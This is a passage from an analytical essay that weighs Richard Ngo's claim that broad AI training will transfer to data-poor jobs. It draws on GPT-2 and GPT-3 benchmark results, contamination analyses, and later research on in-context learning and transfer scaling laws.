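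The history of AI agents also complicates Ngo's suggestion of starting in a simulated world. Karpathy calls the field's focus on game-playing agents, which began around 2013, a misstep. At OpenAI he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, and he now thinks it was far too early for that. An agent that presses keys more or less at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of language models, which already have useful representations of the world. This is evidence against starting in simulation, but it supports transfer, because the agents succeed by reusing what they learned from text.

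Karpathy also believes that people use reinforcement learning mainly for movement and hardly at all for intellectual problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, saying that he can better predict his own and other people's behavior by assuming that people do use it for intellectual problems. He adds that people use it more intelligently than pure reinforcement learning does because they choose their own training data. If he is right, the way executives learn on the job is closer to current AI training than Karpathy thinks.

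Some AI safety researchers draw a much stronger conclusion from evolution. They argue that human minds, once evolved, gained abilities far faster than evolution could add them, and that training will similarly produce something inside an AI that improves much faster than training can improve it. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, replies that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. Ngo's claim about jobs does not require such a leap, because skills that improve gradually can still transfer.

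### Which approach comes first for which job

Ngo's predictions vary with the supply of data:

| Job | Training data | What Ngo expected in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Plentiful | Direct training reaches superhuman performance well before generalization does |
| Medicine, law, mathematics | Perhaps enough, if developers can gather it | Direct training may automate most of the tasks |
| Chief executive, entrepreneur, policymaker, field-shaping scientist | Very little | Generalization reaches human-level performance first |

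The clearest counterexample to Ngo's argument would be an AI that learned from business records and simulated companies and could run a real company as well as a person, at a time when no general model could. If a general model with some extra training on business cases reached that level first, Ngo would expect most of its ability to have come from very different tasks. A specialized driving program that outperforms every general model is not evidence against him. A general model that overtakes the specialists in mathematics wouldn't refute him either, since he said only that direct training might achieve a lot in that field.

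His argument gives no dates, but in 2022 he told Filan more about the order in which he expected abilities to arrive. He thought AI would outperform people on a wide range of tasks that take five minutes, an hour or possibly a day before it could handle work that takes six months or a year, such as starting a company or doing long-term research. He guessed that each tenfold increase in length would be about equally difficult. By that reasoning, going from a day to six months, a factor of about 180, should be slightly easier than going from five minutes to a day, a factor of 288. AI would then be able to do the chief executive's job later than ordinary work, but the gap would be smaller than the job's difficulty suggests.

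The four premises could all be true and the conclusion still false. They imply that training directly for these jobs is hard and that the generalization-based approach is possible, but that approach might be harder still. Producing skills that transfer to running a company could take longer than building an adequate simulator. The example of human evolution does not settle which is faster, because evolution took an immense amount of time and nobody was trying the direct approach alongside it. Ngo's main evidence that the generalization-based approach might be fast was GPT-2 and GPT-3.

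## What GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed

Ngo wrote that GPT-2 "achieved state of the art results on many other language tasks" without fine-tuning, but the results Radford and colleagues published support a narrower claim. A year later, GPT-3 did much better than GPT-2 and sometimes matched systems trained for a single task.

### GPT-2

Radford and colleagues built the training data from web pages linked on Reddit, keeping only links with a score of at least three. They took the score as a sign that other users had found the page interesting, educational or just funny. This gave them about 40 gigabytes of text. They left out Wikipedia, because many tests draw on it, and tried to leave out pages that weren't in English. They trained models of four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, and called the largest GPT-2.

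The first tests measured how well the models predicted text from eight existing collections. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses among at each point, so lower is better. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the best earlier system had a perplexity of 46.5. GPT-2 reached 35.8 without training on that collection.

GPT-2 set records on seven of the eight collections. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, where its perplexity was 42.2 and the record was 21.8. Radford and colleagues suggest two reasons: this was the largest collection, so specialized systems had the most to learn from, and its sentences are shuffled, which removes the long-range context that GPT-2 was good at using. GPT-2 made some of its largest gains on small collections. Both results are what one would expect from Ngo's argument, since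 direct training should do best where data is plentiful, but the shuffled sentences make the benchmark a weak test of it.

One of the eight collections, LAMBADA, is closer to a reading test. The model has to supply the last word of a passage, which people can do only if they have read much of the text before it. Earlier language models got 19% right and GPT-2 got 53%. Most of GPT-2's mistakes were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it.

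GPT-2 also scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, seven points above the previous record, though the test has only 273 questions. Each question requires identifying what a pronoun refers to in a sentence like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big."

Its results on other tasks were much weaker. The scores below all measure how closely the model's answers match human ones, but scores in different rows are not comparable.

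| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 55 | Nearly 89 for the best trained system |
| Summarizing news articles | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article, 32.8 for the best system |
| Translating French into English | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system that had learned without translated examples |
| Translating English into French | 5 | Slightly more for replacing each word separately |
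| Answering factual questions | 4.1 | 30 to 50 for systems that can search documents |

The reading result was the best of these. GPT-2 matched or beat three of the four baseline systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers, but it often relied on shortcuts such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage. The factual questions were hard for people too. Alec Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, tried 100 of them and got 14 right.

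Some of the weak results are still good evidence of transfer. To get a summary, the researchers added "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") after the article. Without it, the score fell by 6.4 points, so GPT-2 had learned from ordinary web pages what kind of text follows those letters. The summaries often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. The translation result surprised the researchers because they had filtered most of the French from the training data, leaving only about 10 megabytes, roughly one five-hundredth of what similar translation projects used.

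Ngo's sentence is therefore accurate only if predicting text from a new collection counts as another language task. Radford and colleagues instead treated those tests as GPT-2's training task applied to new kinds of text. The Winograd result fits Ngo's description better, but it is only one test. Radford and colleagues also wrote that GPT-2's performance without fine-tuning was far from usable in practice.

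### How OpenAI tested GPT-3

GPT-3 has almost the same design as GPT-2, but more than 100 times as many weights. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with books and Wikipedia added. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million weights, on the same amount of text, so comparing the models shows how much difference size makes.

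Brown and colleagues ran each test zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot, meaning with no solved examples in the prompt, one, or several. For each test question, they usually drew these examples at random from the task's training set. On multiple-choice tests, they counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, or about 1,400 words.

The GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers defined "zero-shot" differently. Radford and colleagues called all their tests zero-shot because GPT-2's weights stayed the same, but their prompts for translation and factual questions contained examples. Under the GPT-3 paper's definitions, those tests were few-shot. GPT-2's score of 4.1% on Natural Questions, the factual question set, is therefore most comparable with GPT-3's few-shot score of 29.9%.

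Across 42 benchmarks, larger models scored higher on average with or without examples in the prompt, and few-shot scores, where the prompt includes several examples, rose fastest with model size. Brown and colleagues warn against treating the average as a rigorous measure, but they suggest that larger models are better at learning from the prompt. On the LAMBADA benchmark, for example, rewriting the test as a fill-in-the-blank exercise and giving several examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points but raised GPT-3's by 10.

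### GPT-3 against specialized systems

GPT-3's few-shot scores ranged from new records to no better than guessing:

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SuperGLUE (average of eight language tasks) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
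| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| RACE (high school English exams) | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP (reading with numbers) | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 49.4 | 76.1 |

GPT-3's three-point lead over the earlier record on TriviaQA is more impressive than it looks, because GPT-3 had to answer from memory, while the earlier system was fine-tuned on question answering and could look up passages in a database of 21 million documents. Even without examples, GPT-3 scored 64.3%, compared with 50.1% for a fine-tuned model that also had to rely on memory. GPT-3 did less well on the study's other two sets of factual questions, where it needed examples to do at all well.

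On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 was given 32 examples for each of the eight tasks, or 256 in all. BERT-Large averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples. GPT-3 scored slightly higher with about a five-hundredth of the task-specific data, but it had about 500 times as many weights. The best fine-tuned system scored 17 points higher than GPT-3.

In WiC, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Bank" might refer to a river in one and to money in the other. Guessing yes or no gets half the answers right, and GPT-3 did no better, even after Brown and colleagues tried several ways of phrasing the task. GPT-3 was also weak at other tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers suspect this is partly because GPT-3 is designed to process text in one direction, while models such as BERT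 can use the words on both sides.

GPT-3 translated much better than GPT-2. It scored 39.2 from French into English, up from 11.5, and 32.6 from English into French, up from 5. Some of the gain came from seeing more French, because OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's data for English but not GPT-3's. The best systems trained on translated sentences still scored much higher from English into French, at 45.6.

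### Arithmetic and invented tasks

A model may score well on an established benchmark only because the web contains plenty of similar material, so Brown and colleagues made up several tasks of their own.

GPT-3 answered every two-digit addition problem correctly. It got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, about a quarter of four-digit ones, and about a tenth of five-digit ones. Its subtraction results were similar, except that it did better with three digits, at 94.2%. It solved 29.2% of two-digit multiplications. The second-largest model, with 13 billion weights, got only half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right and less than 10% of everything else.

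To find out whether GPT-3 had memorized the answers, the researchers searched its training data for the three-digit problems in the test. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and two of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's mistakes also looked like failed calculations, since it often didn't carry a one. But whatever GPT-3 had learned worked much less well on longer numbers, while a person who has learned column addition can add five-digit numbers almost as reliably as two-digit ones.

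The best evidence that GPT-3 could learn from its prompt came from distorted words. In one task, it had to recover a word whose letters were separated by random punctuation and spaces, such as "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one example and about 67% with 100. Web pages rarely contain this exercise, so the large improvement suggests that GPT-3 learned much of it from the examples. None of the models tested could reverse the letters of a word, although that sounds easier. GPT-3 receives text in chunks that are often most of a word long, so it has to work out the spelling before it can rearrange the letters.

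Brown and colleagues also gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and asked it to use them in sentences. When told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote about two people who "screeghed at each other". All five of its sentences were at least plausible, but that is a very small sample.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggests that GPT-3 learned different tasks in different ways. It probably learned to unscramble words and use invented ones from the prompt, but it must have learned to translate in pretraining, because 64 sentence pairs are too few to learn French from. Other tasks fall in between, such as those the model had already seen in another format.

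### Whether GPT-3 had seen the answers

Contamination means test questions, or close variants of them, are in the training data. OpenAI tried to remove them before training GPT-3, but a bug in the filter left some in, and retraining was too expensive.

Brown and colleagues estimated after training how much memorized answers had raised GPT-3's test scores. They flagged every test question that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, then compared GPT-3's score on the whole test with its score on the unflagged questions. If memorized answers had helped, the second score should be lower.

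The researchers flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks for overlap with the training data, but removing these questions usually made almost no difference to the scores. Many of the flags were false alarms. On three reading tests, for example, more than 90% of the questions had some overlap, but in every case the researchers checked, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers.

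*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, marks two results as doubtful because overlap with the training data may have inflated the scores. The training data included 132 of the 273 Winograd sentences in a different format, and the score fell by 2.6% without the sentences flagged for overlap. On PIQA, a test of everyday physics, the score fell by three points without the flagged questions. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop on PIQA, although it had much less room to memorize, so the flagged questions may simply have been easier, but the researchers could not prove this. They also dropped five text-prediction tests, including the Children's Book Test, because almost all of that text was in the training data.

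The researchers acknowledged that this method could miss the effect of memorization if the remaining questions happened to be easier. They thought this was unlikely to have happened on so many tests at once.

A bigger gap for Ngo's purposes is that the contamination check looks only for the test questions themselves. It would not flag a thousand other solved examples of the same task, which would amount to direct training on the task even though they would not reveal any test answers.

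### How people read the results

People who accepted the same figures still disagreed about what GPT-3 meant. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called its ability to do tasks from few or no examples surprising, but noted that it did not beat specialized models on every task. Participants in a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that these abilities came simply from a bigger model and more data. Several expected much larger models to learn new skills even better.

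The writer Gwern Branwen went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that general intelligence needs only simple artificial neurons and learning methods, applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. Branwen had expected the returns to diminish by about 100 billion weights. Instead, text prediction kept improving up to GPT-3 at the rate that smaller models had suggested. GPT-3 had also learned to pick up tasks from examples, which nobody had designed it to do. Branwen thought varied data had forced it to learn general methods because memorizing every case would have been harder.

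Branwen also thought that the standard benchmarks missed GPT-3's most striking abilities, such as writing jokes and programming tutorials, and suggested something more like Chollet's ARC puzzles. The essay's forecasts still relied partly on benchmarks. Branwen extended the curves by eye and guessed that models with 10 trillion weights would master many of these tests, including WinoGrande, a harder version of the Winograd test. GPT-3 scored 77.7% on WinoGrande, compared with 94% for people. But the smoothest curve shows errors in predicting text, and Branwen admitted that nobody knew which practical abilities would come with each further improvement.

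nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who worked in machine learning and had enjoyed using GPT-2, was disappointed. He considered GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". The earlier model had shown that making language models much bigger worked surprisingly well, and by 2020 everyone in the field knew this. Nor did he see much learning in the SuperGLUE results. One example helped, but after that the curve looked nearly flat to him. Brown and colleagues saw a steady improvement in the same graph.

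His objection to the arithmetic test is more fundamental. GPT-3 may have learned ordinary arithmetic from the web, in which case the examples in the prompt only indicate which task to do. Or it may be able to learn any system of rules from examples, including a false arithmetic in which the plus sign means something else. The second ability would be extraordinary in a language model, but the test could not show which of the two GPT-3 had. The prompts contained 50 solved problems, and nostalgebraist asked what anyone who already knew how to add could learn from the fiftieth. He found the made-up words much more interesting and could not understand why the researchers had tried so few.

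Readers replied that GPT-3 had confirmed what the GPT-2 results suggested, that larger models would become more capable and more general. nostalgebraist answered that the average obscured large differences between tasks. Few-shot scores were still rising with model size on some tasks, such as WinoGrande and several translation tests, but had nearly leveled off far below the fine-tuned systems on others, including WiC and most of the reading tests.

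He also doubted that few-shot prompting would be useful in practice. In his experience, spending a few days preparing a dataset for the exact problem gave better results than anything he could do without one. This is a strong argument for tasks such as sorting customer complaints, where a few days' work can produce thousands of examples. It does not apply to running a company, because no such dataset is available.

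Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, longtime critics of claims about language models, looked for failures of everyday reasoning. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they describe giving GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person accidentally adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words go together without understanding what they refer to. Brown and colleagues had noticed similar problems, such as difficulty with the question of whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

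Failures like these show that GPT-3 was unreliable, but they don't show how often it failed. Open-ended answers can also be hard to grade. When critics called a sentence about someone named Moshe and "the spirit of the season" meaningless, nostalgebraist asked how they could know that without being told who Moshe was or what season it was. By late 2021, when he wrote *larger language models may disappoint you*, he thought nearly everyone was either too impressed by the prospect of larger models or not impressed enough.

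### Ngo and Yudkowsky on GPT-3

In 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky how much GPT-3's "shallow pattern-memorisation" supported Paul Christiano's view of general intelligence over Yudkowsky's own. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected more gradual progress. Yudkowsky agreed that it was some evidence for a similar view held by Dario Amodei, one of GPT-3's creators, because Amodei had more or less predicted it. But Yudkowsky was not persuaded that developers could reach human level just by extending the same design to 300 trillion weights, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had.

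Ngo thought there was a continuous spectrum from memorizing patterns to general intelligence. To memorize more patterns, a system has to start representing them abstractly and inferring some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, it gradually develops a model of that world. Ngo admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before GPT-2 and GPT-3, so his theory deserved less credit for fitting them. Yudkowsky replied that even if the spectrum exists, models like GPT-3 might get stuck partway along it, as earlier designs had.

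Ngo then suggested a test in which someone at the 10th percentile of intelligence would study an introductory economics textbook for a month. The person and GPT-3 would then answer the same questions, such as whether printing money raises inflation. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook, and said it would be fairer to have the person read a thousand online arguments about inflation and practice writing more of them. He accepted that GPT-3's knowledge covered more subjects than such a person's, but thought that the person could overtake it in any narrow area with enough training. He said many people at that level could also learn to multiply six-digit numbers if someone paid them well, which GPT-3 could not do.

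Ngo asked what Yudkowsky would think if a later model could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether its arguments would be new. If the model had found them on the internet, he would not take the debate as a sign that it could do science. Ngo pointed out that it is hard to check whether arguments are new, and that most professors might not meet that standard. The same problem affects the evidence for Ngo's approach, because recombining familiar ideas may be enough for a great deal of professional work but probably not for the field-shaping science that Ngo expected general systems to reach first.

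### Later tests of few-shot learning

Later researchers examined more closely whether few-shot scores measure learning. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct answers in the prompt with random ones, so an enthusiastic film review might be labelled "negative". If a model were learning the task from the examples, its accuracy should have fallen sharply. Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format.

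This is good evidence that models often recognize a task they already know, as Brown and colleagues had suspected. But this finding does not explain the results on distorted words, where there is no short list of possible answers and accuracy rose so much with more examples. Recognition is also compatible with transfer. If a model learned to judge the tone of a review by predicting ordinary text, it acquired that skill without anyone training it for the purpose. Whether this counts as generalization in Ngo's sense depends on how many solved examples of the task the training text contained.

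Arithmetic gave researchers a way to measure the influence of training data. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues studied smaller models similar to GPT-3 whose training data was public, and counted how often each number appeared in it. The models did better on problems with common numbers. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. Searching the training data for exact problems, as OpenAI had done, would not reveal this pattern. The models may have learned a real but unreliable method that worked best on familiar numbers, but a system that had fully learned to multiply should be about as accurate with rare numbers as with common ones.

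Changmao Li and Jeffrey Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, looked for the problem that the 13-word check misses. They found that models did surprisingly better on datasets released before their training data was collected than on datasets released afterward. On classification tasks where contamination was impossible, the models rarely did significantly better than a program that always gives the most common answer. Newer datasets might also be harder, so the dates alone do not prove contamination, but Li and Flanigan also got models to reproduce examples of some tasks.

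In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, Adrian de Wynter (2025) tried to separate the effects of memorization, pretraining and the wording of prompts. He argued that few-shot prompting counts as learning in a mathematical sense, and found it effective but limited on unseen tasks. Accuracy varied considerably even between tasks with a similar formal structure. These results make it unlikely that all few-shot success is recall, but they also make success on one new task a poor predictor of success on another.

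These findings weaken any argument Ngo could make from GPT-3's benchmark scores more than one based on its invented tasks. A classification benchmark from 2018 may have been copied and discussed in many places online by the time OpenAI collected its data, but nobody had written about an invented activity like screeging.

### What the evidence supported in 2020

GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave good evidence for the premise that artificial training can produce reusable skills, at least within language. OpenAI had trained both models only to predict text, but GPT-3 showed some useful ability on dozens of tests, and larger versions usually did better. On most tests, though, systems trained specifically for the task still outperformed GPT-3, often by a wide margin.

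The comparison with specialized systems also came almost entirely from tasks with plenty of data. Most of the benchmarks had their own training sets, which developers had used to build those systems. Ngo expected direct training to do well on such tasks, so GPT-3's weaker results there are not strong evidence against his argument. Using a made-up word in a sentence is more like the low-data tasks he discussed, but it is much easier than running a company.

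None of the tests involved long tasks either. Most required a word, a number or a short phrase. The longest outputs that Brown and colleagues graded were news articles of about 500 words. Readers could distinguish these from real articles only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The articles only had to sound plausible, because GPT-3 had no access to the facts. In longer passages, it sometimes became incoherent or contradicted itself. Its prompt had room for only about 1,400 words, so it could not have read most companies' annual reports, let alone kept track of a strategy for several years.

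## How broad training produces skills that transfer

Broad training might give a model general methods that work on almost any problem, or a huge stock of narrow skills, such as converting dates or spotting sarcasm. Either could explain GPT-3's mixed scores, but performance on unfamiliar tasks should differ. A model with general methods should do about as well on a new task as on an equally difficult familiar one, while a model with narrow skills should do worse the further a task is from its training data. Researchers have tested this mostly on small models, because they can control everything those models see in training.

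### Two accounts of few-shot learning

In few-shot learning, usually called in-context learning, a model may be recognizing a task from pretraining or learning a new one as it reads the prompt. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls the first task recognition and the second task learning.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) gave the recognition account a mathematical form. To predict how a document continues, a model has to infer what kind of document it is, since a page that starts as a recipe will probably continue as one. Xie et al. argue that a model treats a few-shot prompt the same way and infers what its examples have in common.

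Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can translate English into French or Spanish and starts 90% confident that the user wants French. The prompt then pairs "cheese" with "queso", which is 20 times as probable if the task is Spanish. The odds shift from 9:1 for French to 20:9 for Spanish, a 69% probability of Spanish. A second Spanish example raises this to 98%. By the fiftieth example there is almost nothing left to infer, which would explain nostalgebraist's puzzle of why anyone who can add would need 50 solved sums. This process could not teach Spanish to a model that had never learned any.

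Xie and Liang proved that recognition can work even when prompts do not look like ordinary documents, but their proof covers only artificial text that follows simple statistical rules. Small networks trained on such text showed few-shot learning.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* isolates task learning by replacing meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols. For example, film reviews might be labeled with two symbols instead of "positive" and "negative", and the symbols might change meaning from one prompt to the next. The model can learn their meaning only by comparing the reviews with their labels. Even this test does not rule out recognition, because a model that can already judge a review's tone only has to learn which symbol goes with which tone.

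Models probably do both. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured the two abilities throughout pretraining and found that they competed. Models did worse at few-shot learning overall when the competition was stronger. They got a pair of small models to outperform one with more than twice as many weights by combining the two abilities more carefully.

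### How many tasks it takes

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied a task simple enough that they could calculate exactly what each account predicts. They used transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and most later language models, but trained them on numbers instead of text.

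Each task is a list of eight numbers hidden from the model. To produce an answer, a program multiplies each of eight input numbers by the matching hidden number, sums the results and adds a little random noise. For example, with two-number lists and no noise, the hidden numbers 2 and −1 turn the input (3, 1) into 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The model receives up to 16 inputs with their answers, all from the same task, and has to predict each answer from its input and the pairs before it.

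If the model has practiced on a fixed set of tasks, the best strategy for those tasks is recall. It compares the examples with every task in the set and gives each task a weight of

exp(−S ÷ 2σ²),

where S is the sum of the squared errors that the task would have made on the examples so far, and σ² measures the noise, usually 0.25 in these experiments. A task whose squared errors total 1 gets about 400 times as much weight as one whose errors total 4. The model then uses the weighted average of the tasks it knows.

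The best strategy for new tasks is ridge regression, which calculates the hidden numbers directly from the examples:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here X contains the inputs, y contains the answers, and I is the identity matrix. The σ²I term limits how much noise distorts the estimate. The formula does not require a list of known tasks.

Raventós and colleagues then varied the number of training tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the models behaved almost exactly like the recall strategy, and did very well on those tasks but badly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved toward ridge regression. At about 33,000, they solved new tasks as well as ridge regression did, and much better than the recall strategy would have with the same training tasks.

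Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks, more practice on the same tasks moved the models toward recall. Above the threshold, it moved them toward ridge regression. This is strange because training rewards accuracy only on the training tasks, where recall is always at least as accurate as ridge regression. The models could solve new tasks only because they had not learned the best solution to the training problem.

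The model could learn to handle new tasks without training on every possible one. When the hidden lists grew from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the threshold only about doubled each time, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. If something similar holds for language, a model might learn to handle new tasks after training on a small fraction of the possible ones. Raventós and colleagues are cautious about this because nobody knows how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them.

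### Why models generalize when recall would score better

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the result as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. A network tends to learn simple solutions first. A single method for solving any task is simpler than a list of 20,000 tasks, so the network tends to use it until the extra accuracy of recall outweighs the extra complexity. Using this trade-off and three adjustable numbers, they predicted the behavior of transformers throughout training very accurately on regression and two other artificial tasks.

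The same trade-off explains why generalization can be temporary. With a moderate number of tasks, models first learned the general method and later replaced it with recall. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simpler learning method trained on only 16 regression tasks and described generalization as a milestone on the way to memorization.

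The threshold may not be permanent. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time a model takes to switch from generalization to recall grows faster than the number of tasks. A model above the threshold might therefore memorize its tasks if it trained long enough. Raventós and colleagues had partly tested this by training a smaller model four times as long, and its threshold stayed the same.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives evidence of a real threshold in another artificial setting. The time to memorize grew roughly as 1 ÷ (7,000 − K)², where K is the number of tasks. Going from 3,500 tasks to 6,300 would multiply the time by 25, and at 7,000 it would become infinite. The paper presents the threshold as a hypothesis, since no experiment can show that a model will never memorize.

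### How different the tasks have to be

All the new tasks in these regression experiments resembled the old ones. In the work of Raventós and colleagues, the new tasks differed only in eight numbers drawn from the same distribution. Their models still met the standard in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems that counts solving a task absent from pretraining as true in-context learning.

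Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested models on tasks that differed more from the training tasks. They treated each task as a direction in ten-dimensional space, trained models only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, and tested them on directions outside that range.

When the training range extended less than about 120° from its center, the models did well on new tasks inside the range and badly outside it. With wider ranges, they did well on every direction, including the one opposite the center. But these models had little left to generalize to, because in ten dimensions about 94% of directions lie within 120° of any given one. When the answers were noisy, the change came at about 135°, a range that covers more than 99% of directions.

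Even with a range of 45°, which covers less than 1% of directions, the models did better outside it than they could have by using the nearest task they knew. But they did much worse there than on familiar tasks.

Specialization also helped when the prompt contained only a few examples. Models trained on a narrow range were then more accurate within it than ordinary least squares, a standard general method. Training had already narrowed the likely answers, so the models needed fewer examples. An employer whose work never changes might reasonably prefer such a model.

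Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 models, varying both the number of tasks and the range of directions. Models trained on few tasks memorized them. Models trained on many similar tasks could handle new tasks of the same kind, but only those trained on many varied tasks could handle different kinds.

### How much data transfer saves

The regression experiments show when transfer happens, but Ngo's argument also depends on how much training data transfer can replace. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this at OpenAI. They were especially interested in tasks with little data and no perfect simulator, like the chief executive's job in Ngo's example.

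They trained some models only on code in the programming language Python. Others learned from ordinary text first and then continued on Python. For each pretrained model, the researchers asked how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without pretraining. When Python was scarce, the answer followed a simple formula:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β.

D_T is the effective data transferred, or the amount of Python that pretraining saved, and D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, both in characters. N is the number of weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and word positions. The constant k sets the overall scale, and the exponents α and β determine how fast the savings grow with fine-tuning data and model size. For transfer from text to Python, the estimates are 19,000 for k, 0.18 for α and 0.38 for β.

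Take a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python. The formula gives

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 142 million characters.

Changing one quantity at a time shows what matters most:

| Weights | Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Python saved (characters) | Saved ÷ used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 300,000 | 142 million | about 470 |
| 40 million | 3 million | 215 million | about 72 |
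| 400 million | 300,000 | 341 million | about 1,140 |

Ten times as much fine-tuning data multiplies the savings by about 1.5, and a model ten times as large multiplies them by about 2.4. A tenfold increase in model size has about the same effect as a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data. The formula is approximate. For the case in the first row, Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of about 1,000 from their measurements, twice what the formula gives.

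The result fits Ngo's argument well. Pretraining saves the most data, relative to the amount available, when data is scarce, and larger models benefit more. When Python data was plentiful, pretraining could do harm. Million-weight models pretrained on text never caught up with models of the same size trained only on Python. The researchers called this ossification, as if early training had set the weights too firmly to change. They did not try hard to fix it, and larger models may not have the problem.

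Most of the benefit must have come from ordinary text, not from any Python already mixed into it. The researchers tested this by adding a known amount of Python, equal to 0.3% of the text, which was about as much as would have explained the models' performance before fine-tuning. If Python already in the text had been the explanation, the effective amount should have doubled, but it increased 4.5 times.

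Replacing half of the text with code in other programming languages improved performance before fine-tuning about as much as using ten times the Python code would have. The researchers had guessed that this related training would help more, and concluded that it is best to train on the target itself when possible.

We can't apply this formula to a chief executive's job, because nobody has measured k and α for it. Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python and did not study reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) later added a term called the transfer gap, which is the error that remains when a model has little data for the target task, no matter how much pretraining it gets. If the transfer gap between internet text and running a company is large, pretraining on more text will not close it.

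### A stock of small skills

Error in predicting text falls smoothly as models grow. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that this could happen because models learn many separate skills, not necessarily because a single general ability improves.

They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of small units, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. A unit might be a fact, or a procedure such as addition, which a model needs in order to continue "2534 + 7261 =". Some units are useful much more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. If the unit in position k on the list helps with a share of predictions proportional to

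k^−(α+1),

then the avoidable error of a model that has learned the first n units is roughly proportional to

n^−α.

This α is unrelated to the one in the transfer formula. Michaud and colleagues estimated it at 0.083 for Pythia, a family of public language models. On that estimate, the thousandth unit is useful about 1,800 times less often than the first, and a model has to learn about 4,000 times as many units to halve its avoidable error.

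One test of the idea used 500 small made-up puzzles, some of which appeared much more often than others. In each puzzle, a network had to tell whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. The network made no progress on a given puzzle for a while and then improved abruptly, but its average performance across all 500 improved smoothly.

Real language models fit the theory less neatly. On most words, Pythia models improved over several increases in size instead of all at once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on several units, but they admit that the units may not be separate, and say the assumption that they are is probably their riskiest. They also took 10,000 predictions of the smallest Pythia model and grouped them by the weights each prediction seemed to depend on. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing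 a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off roughly as the theory predicts, but the measurement was very imprecise.

If the theory is right, it would weaken one version of Ngo's argument. A skill that only chief executives need would rarely help to predict text, so models would learn it very late. General training would prepare models for the job early only if most of the work required skills that are common elsewhere. The theory also treats the units as independent, although people usually learn difficult skills by building on easier ones.

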